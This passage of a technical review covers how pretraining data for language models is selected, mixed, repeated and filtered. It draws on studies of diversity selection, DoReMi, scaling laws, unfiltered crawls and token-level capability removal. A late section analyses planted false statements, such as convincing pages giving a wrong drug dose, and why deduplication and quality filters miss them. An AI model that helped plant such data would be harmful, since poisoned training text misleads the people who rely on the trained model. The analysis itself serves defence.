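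The score also equals the proportional increase in the matrix's determinant when $zz^{\top}$ is added. The determinant measures the squared volume that the embeddings span. Adding the bicycle page raises the determinant from 0.19 to 0.94, an increase of 400%.

The method Lev processes the pool in batches and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring documents. It uses one matrix for all candidates, whereas the earlier method DiSF recomputes a matrix for each one. Lev took 3 hours on one Common Crawl snapshot, compared with 217 for DiSF.

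Models with 1.1 billion parameters averaged 48.9% on seven language tests when trained on the 40% of the web text that Lev selected, compared with 48.4% for DiSF and 47.7% for random selection. DCLM's quality classifier scored highest, at 50.2%, but the model trained on its selection predicted computer code less well than Lev's. The paper concludes that quality filtering discards too much code, although the quality-filtered model still predicted code better than the one trained on random text.

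### DATAMASK and Spokes

Because selecting only for diversity can favour garbled pages, Fan and colleagues' method, DATAMASK, combines quality with diversity. For a selection $U$ of $S$ documents, it maximises

$$f(U)=\lambda\,\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i\in U}Q_i\;-\;(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{2S^2}\sum_{i\in U}\sum_{j\in U}K_{ij},$$

where $Q_i$ is a document's quality score, $K_{ij}$ is the similarity between two embeddings, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. In the example with six pages, suppose the similarity is 1 between A and B, 0.9 between C and either of them, and 0.1 between pages on different topics. With $\lambda=0.5$, the three yeast pages score 0.23 and the selection of A, D and E scores 0.33. With $\lambda=0.9$, the yeast pages win by 0.80 to 0.76.

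DATAMASK gives every document an adjustable probability of being selected. It draws 128 random subsets, raises the probabilities of documents in subsets that score above the average of the 128, lowers the probabilities of documents in subsets that score below it, and repeats. In a test on a diversity measure alone, it reached the same value in 98.9% less time than a greedy method, which adds one document at a time and rescores all the others after each choice.

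Fan and colleagues used DATAMASK to choose 1.5 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, after removing the worst 40–50% of documents with a combination of three quality scores. The selection took about 15 hours on 384 GPUs. Averaged over two models, accuracy on 12 tests was 2.6 percentage points higher than with FineWeb and 0.7 points higher than with the best competing dataset. Some of this gain comes from combining the scores, since selecting by their total alone beat FineWeb-Edu.

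Spokes, from June 2026, measures diversity by the gradients that documents produce in a small language model. Its measure, G-Vendi, starts from a table of similarities between the gradients. It divides the table's eigenvalues by their sum to get shares $\lambda_i$ and computes

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big).$$

G-Vendi is roughly the number of distinct gradient directions in the selection. It is 1 for three identical gradients, 3 for three perpendicular ones, and 1.9 for two identical gradients and a third perpendicular to them. Spokes gives each document a weight, adjusts the weights to increase a combination of average quality and G-Vendi, and keeps the documents with the largest weights.

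The table compares average accuracy in the two sets of experiments. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Unselected or random | SemDeDup | FineWeb-Edu's classifier | Quality and diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, FineWeb, 1.5 billion parameters | 44.9% | 43.8% | 46.8% | 48.1% |
| Fan and colleagues, FineWeb, 7 billion parameters | 50.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 52.6% |
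| Lee and colleagues, FineWeb, 1 billion parameters | 45.1% | 44.0% | 44.6% | 46.5% |
| Lee and colleagues, DCLM data, 1 billion parameters | 52.5% | 52.5% | 53.0% | 54.0% |

Selecting for both quality and diversity gave the best average in every row. Selecting for diversity alone with Spokes added only 0.4 to 0.5 points over random selection, which could be due to chance. The pages Spokes chose for both quality and diversity had lower average quality scores than those chosen for quality alone (2.95 compared with 3.18), yet they produced better models.

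### DoReMi

These methods spread a selection over many subjects, but they don't determine how much of each subject a model needs. Developers usually make that decision for whole sources. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, set the weights with two small models:

1. Train a reference model on the default mix of sources.
2. Start training a proxy model of the same size, with equal weights for all sources.
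3. At each step, subtract the reference model's loss on each token from the proxy's, and count negative results as zero. The average for a source is its excess loss.
4. Multiply each source's weight by $e$ raised to the power of its excess loss, then rescale the weights to sum to one. A tiny equal share for every source keeps any weight from reaching zero.
5. Update the proxy model with the weighted loss.
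6. At the end, average the weights over all steps and use them as the mix for the large model.

If three equally weighted sources have excess losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, one update changes their weights to 44%, 29% and 27%. The method applies reducible loss to whole sources, so it favours those the proxy can still learn from.

Using 280-million-parameter models, DoReMi raised the share of general web pages in the Pile from 11% to 61% and cut the share of scientific papers from arXiv from 11% to 0.4%. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on this mix averaged 6.5 percentage points higher on five tests than one trained on the default mix, and it reached that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. Choosing the weights took 8% of the computation needed to train the larger model.

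The loss fell on all 22 sources, including those given less weight. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable text needs few examples and very unpredictable text has little that can be learned, so both can be given less weight in favour of sources that also improve learning on the others. A one-billion-parameter proxy gave the most weight to a different web collection, so the weights depend on the size of the proxy.

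### Predicting a good mix from many small runs

Another approach trains many small models on different mixes and fits a formula that predicts the results of untried ones. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, developed such a method for the language model Olmo 3. For each test $i$, they predict the loss from the vector of source shares $p$ with

$$\hat f_i(p)=c_i+e^{A_i^{\top}p},$$

where the small runs determine $c_i$ and $A_i$. The software then searches for the mix with the lowest average predicted loss. Chen and colleagues recommend at least $3(m+1)$ runs for $m$ sources or topics, which is 75 runs for 24 topics.

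The search stays fairly close to the pool's natural proportions, because the mix with the best predicted result was not the best in practice. It also limits how often any text repeats. For example, if a source has 50 billion tokens and may appear at most four times in a run of one trillion tokens, its share cannot exceed 20%.

Developers keep adding and revising sources, and recalculating the whole mix each time takes many small training runs. Chen and colleagues instead kept the proportions among unchanged sources and recalculated the rest. Over five updates, this took 74% fewer small runs than recalculating the whole mix and achieved 95% of the improvement.

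The added computation depends on the size of the small models as well as their number. For a target with one billion parameters and 5.8 billion tokens, Xu and colleagues estimate in their survey of data strategies that 512 very small runs add 9% to the computation and DoReMi adds 19%. Data Mixing Laws, which uses 103 larger runs, adds 367%. The developer can spread this added computation over several large models if the same mix suits them all.

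### Whether small-model mixes hold for large models

The ranking of mixes transfers fairly well between models of moderately different sizes. Chen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between models with 30 million and one billion parameters, but only 0.73 when the smaller model had one million. *MergeMix* (2026) used an eight-billion-parameter model to find a mix that beat a manually tuned one on a 16-billion-parameter model.

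The best proportions still change with scale. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that larger models do best with more knowledge data and less mathematics and code. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts such shifts from small runs. Its predicted mix for a model with 700 million parameters trained on 16 billion tokens did better than the mix that was best for a model with 200 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that very small models are unreliable for choosing a mix when the target includes mathematics and code, because they get too little training to learn either.

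Longer training causes a separate problem, which *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) isolated by keeping the model size fixed. Suppose a high-quality source has 120 million tokens and makes up 10% of the mix. The full run of 9.6 billion tokens repeats the source eight times, but a trial run of 600 million tokens uses only half of it. The trial therefore makes giving this source a large share look better than it will be in the full run. If the trial draws on only a sixteenth of the source, it also repeats that data eight times.

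For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, one corrected trial predicted the best share of web text to within 10 to 15 percentage points, while an ordinary trial was off by 70 to 85 points. Ordinary trials at two lengths were about as accurate as the corrected trial, but together used 19% of the full run's tokens. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, the correction made a single trial less accurate.

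The learning rate of the small models matters too. Wang and colleagues compared 23 datasets on a 125-million-parameter model and on a one-billion-parameter model whose settings they tuned for each dataset. The two models often ranked the datasets differently when the small one used the usual learning rate, but their rankings had a correlation above 0.95 when it used a much lower one. The lower rate made the small model's losses worse but its ranking more useful for choosing data. None of these results covers models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and Xu and colleagues conclude that no current method guarantees that a mix will transfer beyond the sizes tested.

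### What one weight per source hides

Developers who weight whole sources have only a few dozen weights to test in small training runs, but the result depends on how they divide the data. Xu and colleagues grouped 115,839 documents by source, by meaning and by gradient, and the three groupings differed substantially.

DoReMi's mix for the Pile draws most of the training data from general web pages, and it gives clear explanations, advertisements and copies of both the same weight. Dividing the web pages by topic allows finer choices. Chen and colleagues found that the best mixes may leave out some topics, perhaps because those topics contain little of use. But within a topic, a page and its copy still get the same weight. Developers therefore usually remove duplicates and filter individual pages before they set the weights of the remaining sources.

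## How much to discard as compute grows

How strictly to filter those pages depends on how long the model will train. A stricter filter leaves better documents but fewer of them, and a training run longer than the filtered dataset has to repeat documents. For example, the best tenth of Nemotron-CC contains about 630 billion tokens, according to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). A run of 15 trillion tokens, a typical length for a large model, would pass over it about 24 times.

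### What repetition costs

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts the loss of a larger one. In the widely used Chinchilla law, a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens has a loss of

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The constant $E$ is the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the dataset grows. The law assumes that every token is new.

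Muennighoff and colleagues extended the law to repeated data in 2023 by replacing $D$ with a smaller, effective number of tokens. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, give the formula. For $U$ distinct tokens and $R$ further passes after the first, it is

$$\hat D=U\left[1+R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right],$$

where the constant $R^*$ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. However long training lasts, the effective number cannot exceed $U(1+R^*)$. Zhou and colleagues summarise the finding as a rule of thumb: about four passes are as good as new data, and later ones add less and less.

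Suppose $R^*$ is 15 and a pool has 10 trillion tokens, of which a strict filter keeps one trillion.

| Length of the run | Passes over the filtered data | Effective tokens | Passes over the whole pool | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 trillion tokens | 4 | 3.7 trillion | 0.4 | 4 trillion |
| 40 trillion tokens | 40 | 14.9 trillion | 4 | 37.2 trillion |

In the short training run, repeating the filtered data makes it only slightly less useful. In the long one, the unfiltered pool supplies 2.5 times as many effective tokens as the filtered data, so filtering helps only if the documents it keeps are good enough to make up for the difference.

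Lovelace and colleagues found the formula too optimistic, because it never lets the loss rise, while real models eventually get worse with repetition. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to one billion parameters for up to 16 passes over web text. The simplest of their own formulas counts repeated tokens as new but adds a penalty for overfitting,

$$P\,R\,\frac{N}{U},$$

where $P$ is a fitted constant. In the 40-trillion-token example, the strict filter divides $U$ by ten and raises $R$ from 3 to 39, so it multiplies the penalty by 130.

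In a test with 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (arithmetic operations), the optimum under the Chinchilla law was a model with 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data, while under the most detailed version of the new law it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The first model reached a perplexity ($e$ raised to the loss) of 20.4 and the second 17.7. Stronger weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training, reduced the penalty constant by about 70%.

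Many recent large models are mixture-of-experts models, which tolerate repeated data less well than ordinary ones. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of parameters, so it has far more parameters than it uses for any one token. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with ordinary ones that use the same number of parameters per token. At 80 million parameters per token, repeating the data eight times did little harm to ordinary models, but mixture-of-experts models began to do worse at four repetitions and fell behind the ordinary ones at 32. The damage depended on the total number of parameters. Strong dropout kept the mixture-of-experts models ahead even at 64 repetitions, but no remedy made repeated data as good as new data.

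Mixing repeated text with fresh text can also help. When Jha and colleagues mixed repeated scientific papers with web pages that appeared only once, repetition did less harm to the model's predictions of scientific text. Mixing did not help with repeated computer code, perhaps because code has less in common with web pages.

Repeating the best documents can hurt a model more than training on slightly worse ones. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), the top 1% of documents by quality score gave better results early in training, but the next 9% did better later. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with the next 9%. At low compute, however, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that repeating strictly filtered data can beat a single pass over a larger, loosely filtered set.

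### The best share to keep

A filter can be too strict. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, a 2021 paper by Gao, reports that aggressive filtering made a GPT-like model worse at many tasks. Gao suspected that a strict filter optimises the classifier's score at the expense of what the score is meant to measure. In 2024, Goyal and colleagues fitted a scaling law that sets the filter's cut-off according to the compute budget. For models that match images with captions, trained on repeated data, they found that looser filters were better at high compute.

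*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* extends this to language models with a method called BETR, which embeds practice questions from ten tests together with ten million web documents. For each question, BETR ranks all the documents by similarity, and it scores each document based on its best rank for any question. It then trains a fastText classifier to recognise the top tenth and uses the classifier to score the rest of the pool.

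The experiments compared models trained on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC. The smallest runs did best with 3% and larger ones with 10%, and the fitted curves favour 30% beyond about 10²³ FLOP. For a run of $C$ FLOP, the best percentage to keep is roughly

$$4\times10^{-5}\,C^{0.25}\ \text{for Nemotron-CC},\qquad 6\times10^{-3}\,C^{0.14}\ \text{for DCLM-RefinedWeb}.$$

| Compute | Nemotron-CC | DCLM-RefinedWeb |
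|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 4% | 4% |
| 10²² FLOP | 13% | 7% |
| 10²³ FLOP | 22% | 10% |
| Compute at which the formula gives 100% | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

Of the four shares tested, 30% is closest to the formulas' value at 10²³ FLOP for Nemotron-CC, and 10% is closest for DCLM-RefinedWeb. The runs behind the curves used at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so everything beyond that is extrapolation. The formulas are little help in deciding when to stop filtering, because the two estimates in the last row differ by a factor of more than 30,000 even though both pools come from Common Crawl. Both pools had already been through some cleaning, so keeping 100% of them is not the same as training on the raw crawl.

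None of these runs repeated data, so a shortage of good documents does not explain the trend. Larger models apparently learn more from varied, noisier text than small ones can.

The trend is also weaker if only the training time grows. Developers often train a fairly small model for very long because it is cheaper to run. With the model fixed at 6.6 billion parameters, the best share grew only as the number of tokens to the power of 0.13. The best of the tested shares rose from 3% to 10% as training went on, but did not reach 30% below 10²⁴ FLOP. The best shares for DataRater's learned filter did not change between 50 million and one billion parameters.

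Filtering still helped in the longest runs, but by less. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens of DCLM-RefinedWeb scored 56.0% on the ten tests without further filtering and 62.3% with BETR. With ten times as many tokens, the scores were 63.3% and 66.5%, about half the earlier lead. On 39 other tests, both of the longer-trained models averaged 44.2%. When BETR targeted those 39 tests instead, the average rose to 46.4%, and the model still beat the one trained without BETR on the original ten.

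Differences between filters can also change with scale. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models, with 100 million to eight billion parameters, on 23 versions of Common Crawl text. Fourteen versions came from filters and deduplication, and nine contained text that a language model had rewritten. The researchers fitted a scaling law to each version and found that all five constants differed between versions.

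A higher exponent makes the loss fall faster as a run grows, while a higher coefficient raises the loss at every size. In these fits the two usually rose together, so a dataset with a steeper curve often started from a higher loss. The curves cross, so the best dataset for small runs may not be the best for large ones. The best dataset also depends on whether compute, data or model size is limited. At the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, the best number of tokens per parameter differed between filters by a factor of up to 182.

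After the curves crossed, the looser filter was not always the better one. Removing exact duplicates left 83% of the text but, according to the fitted curves, cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of about 100. Removing near-duplicates as well cut it further. The exact factors are not very reliable because the curves extend far beyond the models that Ardalani and colleagues trained. Still, it makes sense that duplicates are different from poor documents, because a poor document, unlike a copy, may contain something new.

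*Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes data quality as a variable in the scaling law, and varies it by adding controlled amounts of noise to training text. The effective amount of data fell proportionally less than quality did, so moderately noisy text kept much of its value.

### Training on the unfiltered crawl

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, published in 2026, Mohri and colleagues tested whether a developer with enough compute should filter the crawl at all. They define the value of a dataset as the lowest loss that any model can reach with it, whatever the cost:

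$$\mathcal L^*(D)=\min_{M,N}\ \ell\big(\mathcal A(D,M,N)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal A$ is the training procedure, $M$ the number of parameters and $N$ the number of training steps. In practice, they trained models with 15 million to seven billion parameters for longer and longer, and tuned the weight decay for each.

The experiments used random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens because training on all 240 trillion tokens of the DCLM pool was infeasible. The filters were applied to these samples, so each filtered set made up the same share of its sample as it would of the full pool. The experiments measured average loss on three collections: the English part of C4, the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu, and Cosmopedia, which is machine-written.

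On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions, produced by the English, repetition and stop-word filters, the full RefinedWeb rules, and the complete DCLM-Baseline pipeline. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered text never caught up with those trained on the first four versions, even after 100 billion tokens. From 330 million parameters upward, they beat models trained on any of the five after enough training. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text reached the lowest loss, 3.37.

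The unfiltered sample's win is striking because all three measures favour clean text, and most of the crawl's tokens do not pass the English filter. Repetition probably explains much of the result. The RefinedWeb rules leave about 87 million of the 670 million tokens, so a run long enough for ten passes over the whole sample would make 77 passes over the filtered text. The DCLM-Baseline pipeline leaves only about 14 million tokens. Mohri and colleagues therefore also tried DCLM-Baseline with 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb rules left, and the unfiltered sample still won.

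Larger samples delay the point at which unfiltered text overtakes text filtered with the RefinedWeb rules. The table gives rough figures for the one-billion-parameter model.

| Size of the sample | Passes before the unfiltered text wins | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion tokens | 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | 10 | 100 billion |

When the sample grew 15-fold, the training needed before the filtered text lost its lead grew about 150-fold. Larger models reach this crossing sooner. With an 80-million-parameter model, the filtered text lost its lead on the smallest sample but never on the largest.

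### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues also added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token sample. The first kind was text made of random words from an invented vocabulary of 10,000 words, each three to eight letters long. This text raised the smallest model's loss, but the increase shrank as the models grew. Adding 20% random text even improved the results slightly, perhaps because it reduced overfitting.

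The second kind was web pages with their words in random order, added in amounts up to eight times the size of the original sample. Any amount made the smallest model worse. For the model with 330 million parameters, every amount except the largest lowered the loss after about 11 billion training tokens, or 16 passes over the original sample. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, so a model that sees "France" and "Paris" on the same page can learn that they are related.

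The shuffled pages came from outside the sample, so they added new text when the model was on its sixteenth pass over the old text. The experiment shows that scrambled new text can be more useful than another pass over familiar text, but not that it would help a model that still has fresh pages to train on.

The shuffled pages also did some lasting harm. The model trained with them lost its advantage on the first word of a document, because there was no earlier text to indicate whether the document was shuffled. Its predictions improved a few words later, once there was enough text to distinguish the two cases.

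To explain these results, Mohri and colleagues analyse a model that predicts outputs $Y$ from inputs $X$ with a matrix of rank $r$. The rank limits how many separate patterns the matrix can hold. The data come from several tasks with one pattern each, and the inputs of different tasks do not overlap, so the model can always tell which task it faces. The lowest possible error is

$$\sum_{j>r}\sigma_j^2+\text{noise},$$

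where $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ measure the strength of the patterns, including how often they occur. A model of rank $r$ learns the $r$ strongest and misses the rest.

Suppose 80% of the data is junk with one pattern and 20% is useful text with another. If the two patterns are otherwise equally strong and affect separate outputs, their values of $\sigma^2$ are proportional to 0.8 and 0.2. A model of rank one learns only the junk pattern, so it needs filtering to learn the useful one, but a model of rank two learns both, so filtering no longer matters.

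This explanation fits the difference between small and large models in the experiments. But it covers only the case with unlimited data, so it explains why junk stops doing harm but not why some of it helps. It also holds only if the model can recognise junk from its input.

### How far to trust the estimate of 10³⁰ FLOP

Mohri and colleagues used the crossing points to estimate how much compute it would take for the whole DCLM pool to beat its RefinedWeb version. The estimate depends on how model size and training length grow together, so they made it twice, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, as in the model DeepSeek V4, and once assuming four passes over the pool. Both give about 10³⁰ FLOP. The largest training runs they cite used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2,000 times less, and they cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP runs by 2030.

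The two methods give the same compute but imply very different training runs. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ FLOP would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for 42 passes over the pool. With only four passes, the same compute would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

The extrapolation is also very long. The whole pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest sample. The experiments took a little over 20,000 GPU-hours in total, or at most about 7 × 10²² FLOP if the processors ran at full speed throughout. The estimate is for a single run with more than ten million times as much compute. The almost perfectly straight fitted lines show only that the trend held within the range of the experiments. Pages are also duplicated far more often in the full crawl than in a small random sample, so the pool has less new text than its size suggests. Mohri and colleagues expect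 this duplication to make little difference.

Their choice of loss as the measure also matters. They found similar but noisier trends on three sets of easy test questions. But Nait Saada and colleagues found that strict filters can improve one measure, test accuracy or loss on good text, while worsening the other. The benefit of filtering varies between tests. On Nemotron-CC, BETR reduced the compute needed to match an unfiltered model by a factor of 10.4 on ARC-Easy's science questions, but only 1.8 on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. A developer who cares most about science questions should therefore expect filtering to remain worthwhile at larger compute budgets than the average loss suggests.

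The result also does not carry over to classifiers trained on wrong labels. A language model can recognise a page of junk from its first few words and keep what it learns there separate. But a mislabelled photograph of a moth looks like a correctly labelled one, so a larger network can only tell them apart by memorising them.

An independent comparison by Jha and colleagues points in the same direction. Since strict filtering shrinks the DCLM pool more than 40-fold, they compared one pass over raw text with 32 passes over DCLM-Baseline text, using the same number of training tokens. The raw text gave the lower loss, but the filtered text was better when both had the same number of passes. They expect a moderate filter with a few repetitions to beat both extremes. Their models used only 80 million parameters per token, so the experiment confirms that heavy repetition hurts but does not confirm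 the estimate for very large runs.

Mohri and colleagues tested five filters but no weighting schemes. A model that trains on all the data but gives more weight to good pages might do better than either the filtered or the unfiltered models. They also didn't test mixture-of-experts models, which large developers now commonly use. These models overfit repeated data sooner, which is a reason to filter their training data less, but the experiments don't show how much low-quality data would harm them.

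### False and planted statements

More compute cannot make up for training data that give the wrong answer in a context where the model should give the right one. Mohri and colleagues expect a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" to learn the wrong capital. They did not test this, but they derived the conditions under which a filter would help.

Suppose a large model answers a question according to the share $\pi$ of relevant training documents that support the right answer. Let $\rho$ be the share of false documents that a filter keeps, divided by the share of true ones it keeps. Filtering then lowers the loss on the question by

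$$-\ln\big[\pi+(1-\pi)\rho\big].$$

A filter that keeps half of the true documents and a quarter of the false ones lowers the loss by 0.05 if 90% of the documents are true, and by 0.36 if 40% are. A filter that keeps 10% of the true documents and 20% of the false ones, because the false ones are better written, raises the loss by 0.10 if 90% of the documents are true. The formula does not include the number of parameters or the length of training.

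To see how common false documents are, Mohri and colleagues searched the crawl for keywords from exam questions and had a language model judge the matching pages. For medical genetics, an average of 2.80 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it. The figures were 2.03 and 0.14 for astronomy, and 5.89 and zero for world religions. Most of the pages neither supported nor contradicted the answer. These results suggest that false statements about exam subjects are too rare to justify much filtering. However, the check relied entirely on the language model's judgements and did not cover subjects on which false claims are common online, such as miracle cures.

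A large model may also separate some false claims from the rest of what it learns. Conspiracy sites are usually recognizable, so the model can learn that such claims appear on them. False text is more dangerous when it looks just like reliable text.

Someone who plants false statements would aim for exactly that, so an average over the whole crawl is not reassuring. If only three pages describe a rare drug correctly and someone publishes 30 convincing pages with the wrong dose, about 9% of the relevant documents are right. Longer training would only teach the model this mix more precisely. Deduplication would remove the planted pages if they were copies, but not if each had its own wording. A quality classifier would probably let them through, because it scores how a page is written. Defences that consider who published a page, or check its claims, seem more promising, but Mohri and colleagues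 tested no planted data, so their results don't confirm this reasoning.

### Removing a capability

Sometimes a developer wants the loss on a subject to stay high, for example so that a model cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. The evidence suggests that filtering for this purpose becomes more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this by trying to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in, while keeping related knowledge such as biology.

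They filtered single tokens as well as whole documents, because models can pick up a capability from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from a few phrases scattered through English pages. A document filter can remove such a phrase only by deleting the whole page.

Rathi and Radford labelled tokens using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. They chose about 600 features related to medicine and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered phrases such as "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". Running the autoencoder on a whole training set would take too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier.

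The experiments used two methods to filter the medical tokens. Loss masking leaves the tokens in the text but gives their loss a weight of zero, so the model reads them without learning to predict them. Removal also gives their loss a weight of zero, but it replaces the tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. At the largest size, the model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The model trained with document filtering matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both effects grew with model size. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly reduced knowledge of biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

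The effect of token removal was also harder to undo than that of unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose a capability. Rathi and Radford trained both kinds of model further on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text to recover as one treated with a leading unlearning method. Someone with access to the parameters and enough medical text can still restore the knowledge. Medicine is a far larger subject than any single dangerous capability, so the factor of 7,000 may not apply to such capabilities.

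These results are compatible with those of Mohri and colleagues, who measured how well a model predicts good text in general and found that discarding data eventually makes these predictions worse. Rathi and Radford wanted worse predictions on one subject, and discarding the data on that subject had this effect at every size they tried.

### Toxic text

Removing insults and hate speech from the training data can discard useful text. According to Mohri and colleagues, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model trained on some toxic text represents toxicity more clearly, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove in later training. Rathi and Radford cite this paper and other studies in which models that had seen less toxic text were worse at recognising it.

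Their own models behaved differently when trained to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered the ordinary questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the two tasks differ in what the model has to recognise. After token filtering, medical words are unfamiliar, so the model can learn to refuse whatever it does not know. Toxic remarks consist mostly of words that also appear in harmless text, so the model needs experience of how people use those words to recognise them. Consistent with this, the filtered models could tell medical text from other text but had trouble telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Filtering therefore works better for subjects that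 a model should refuse altogether than for those where it has to distinguish acceptable requests from harmful ones.
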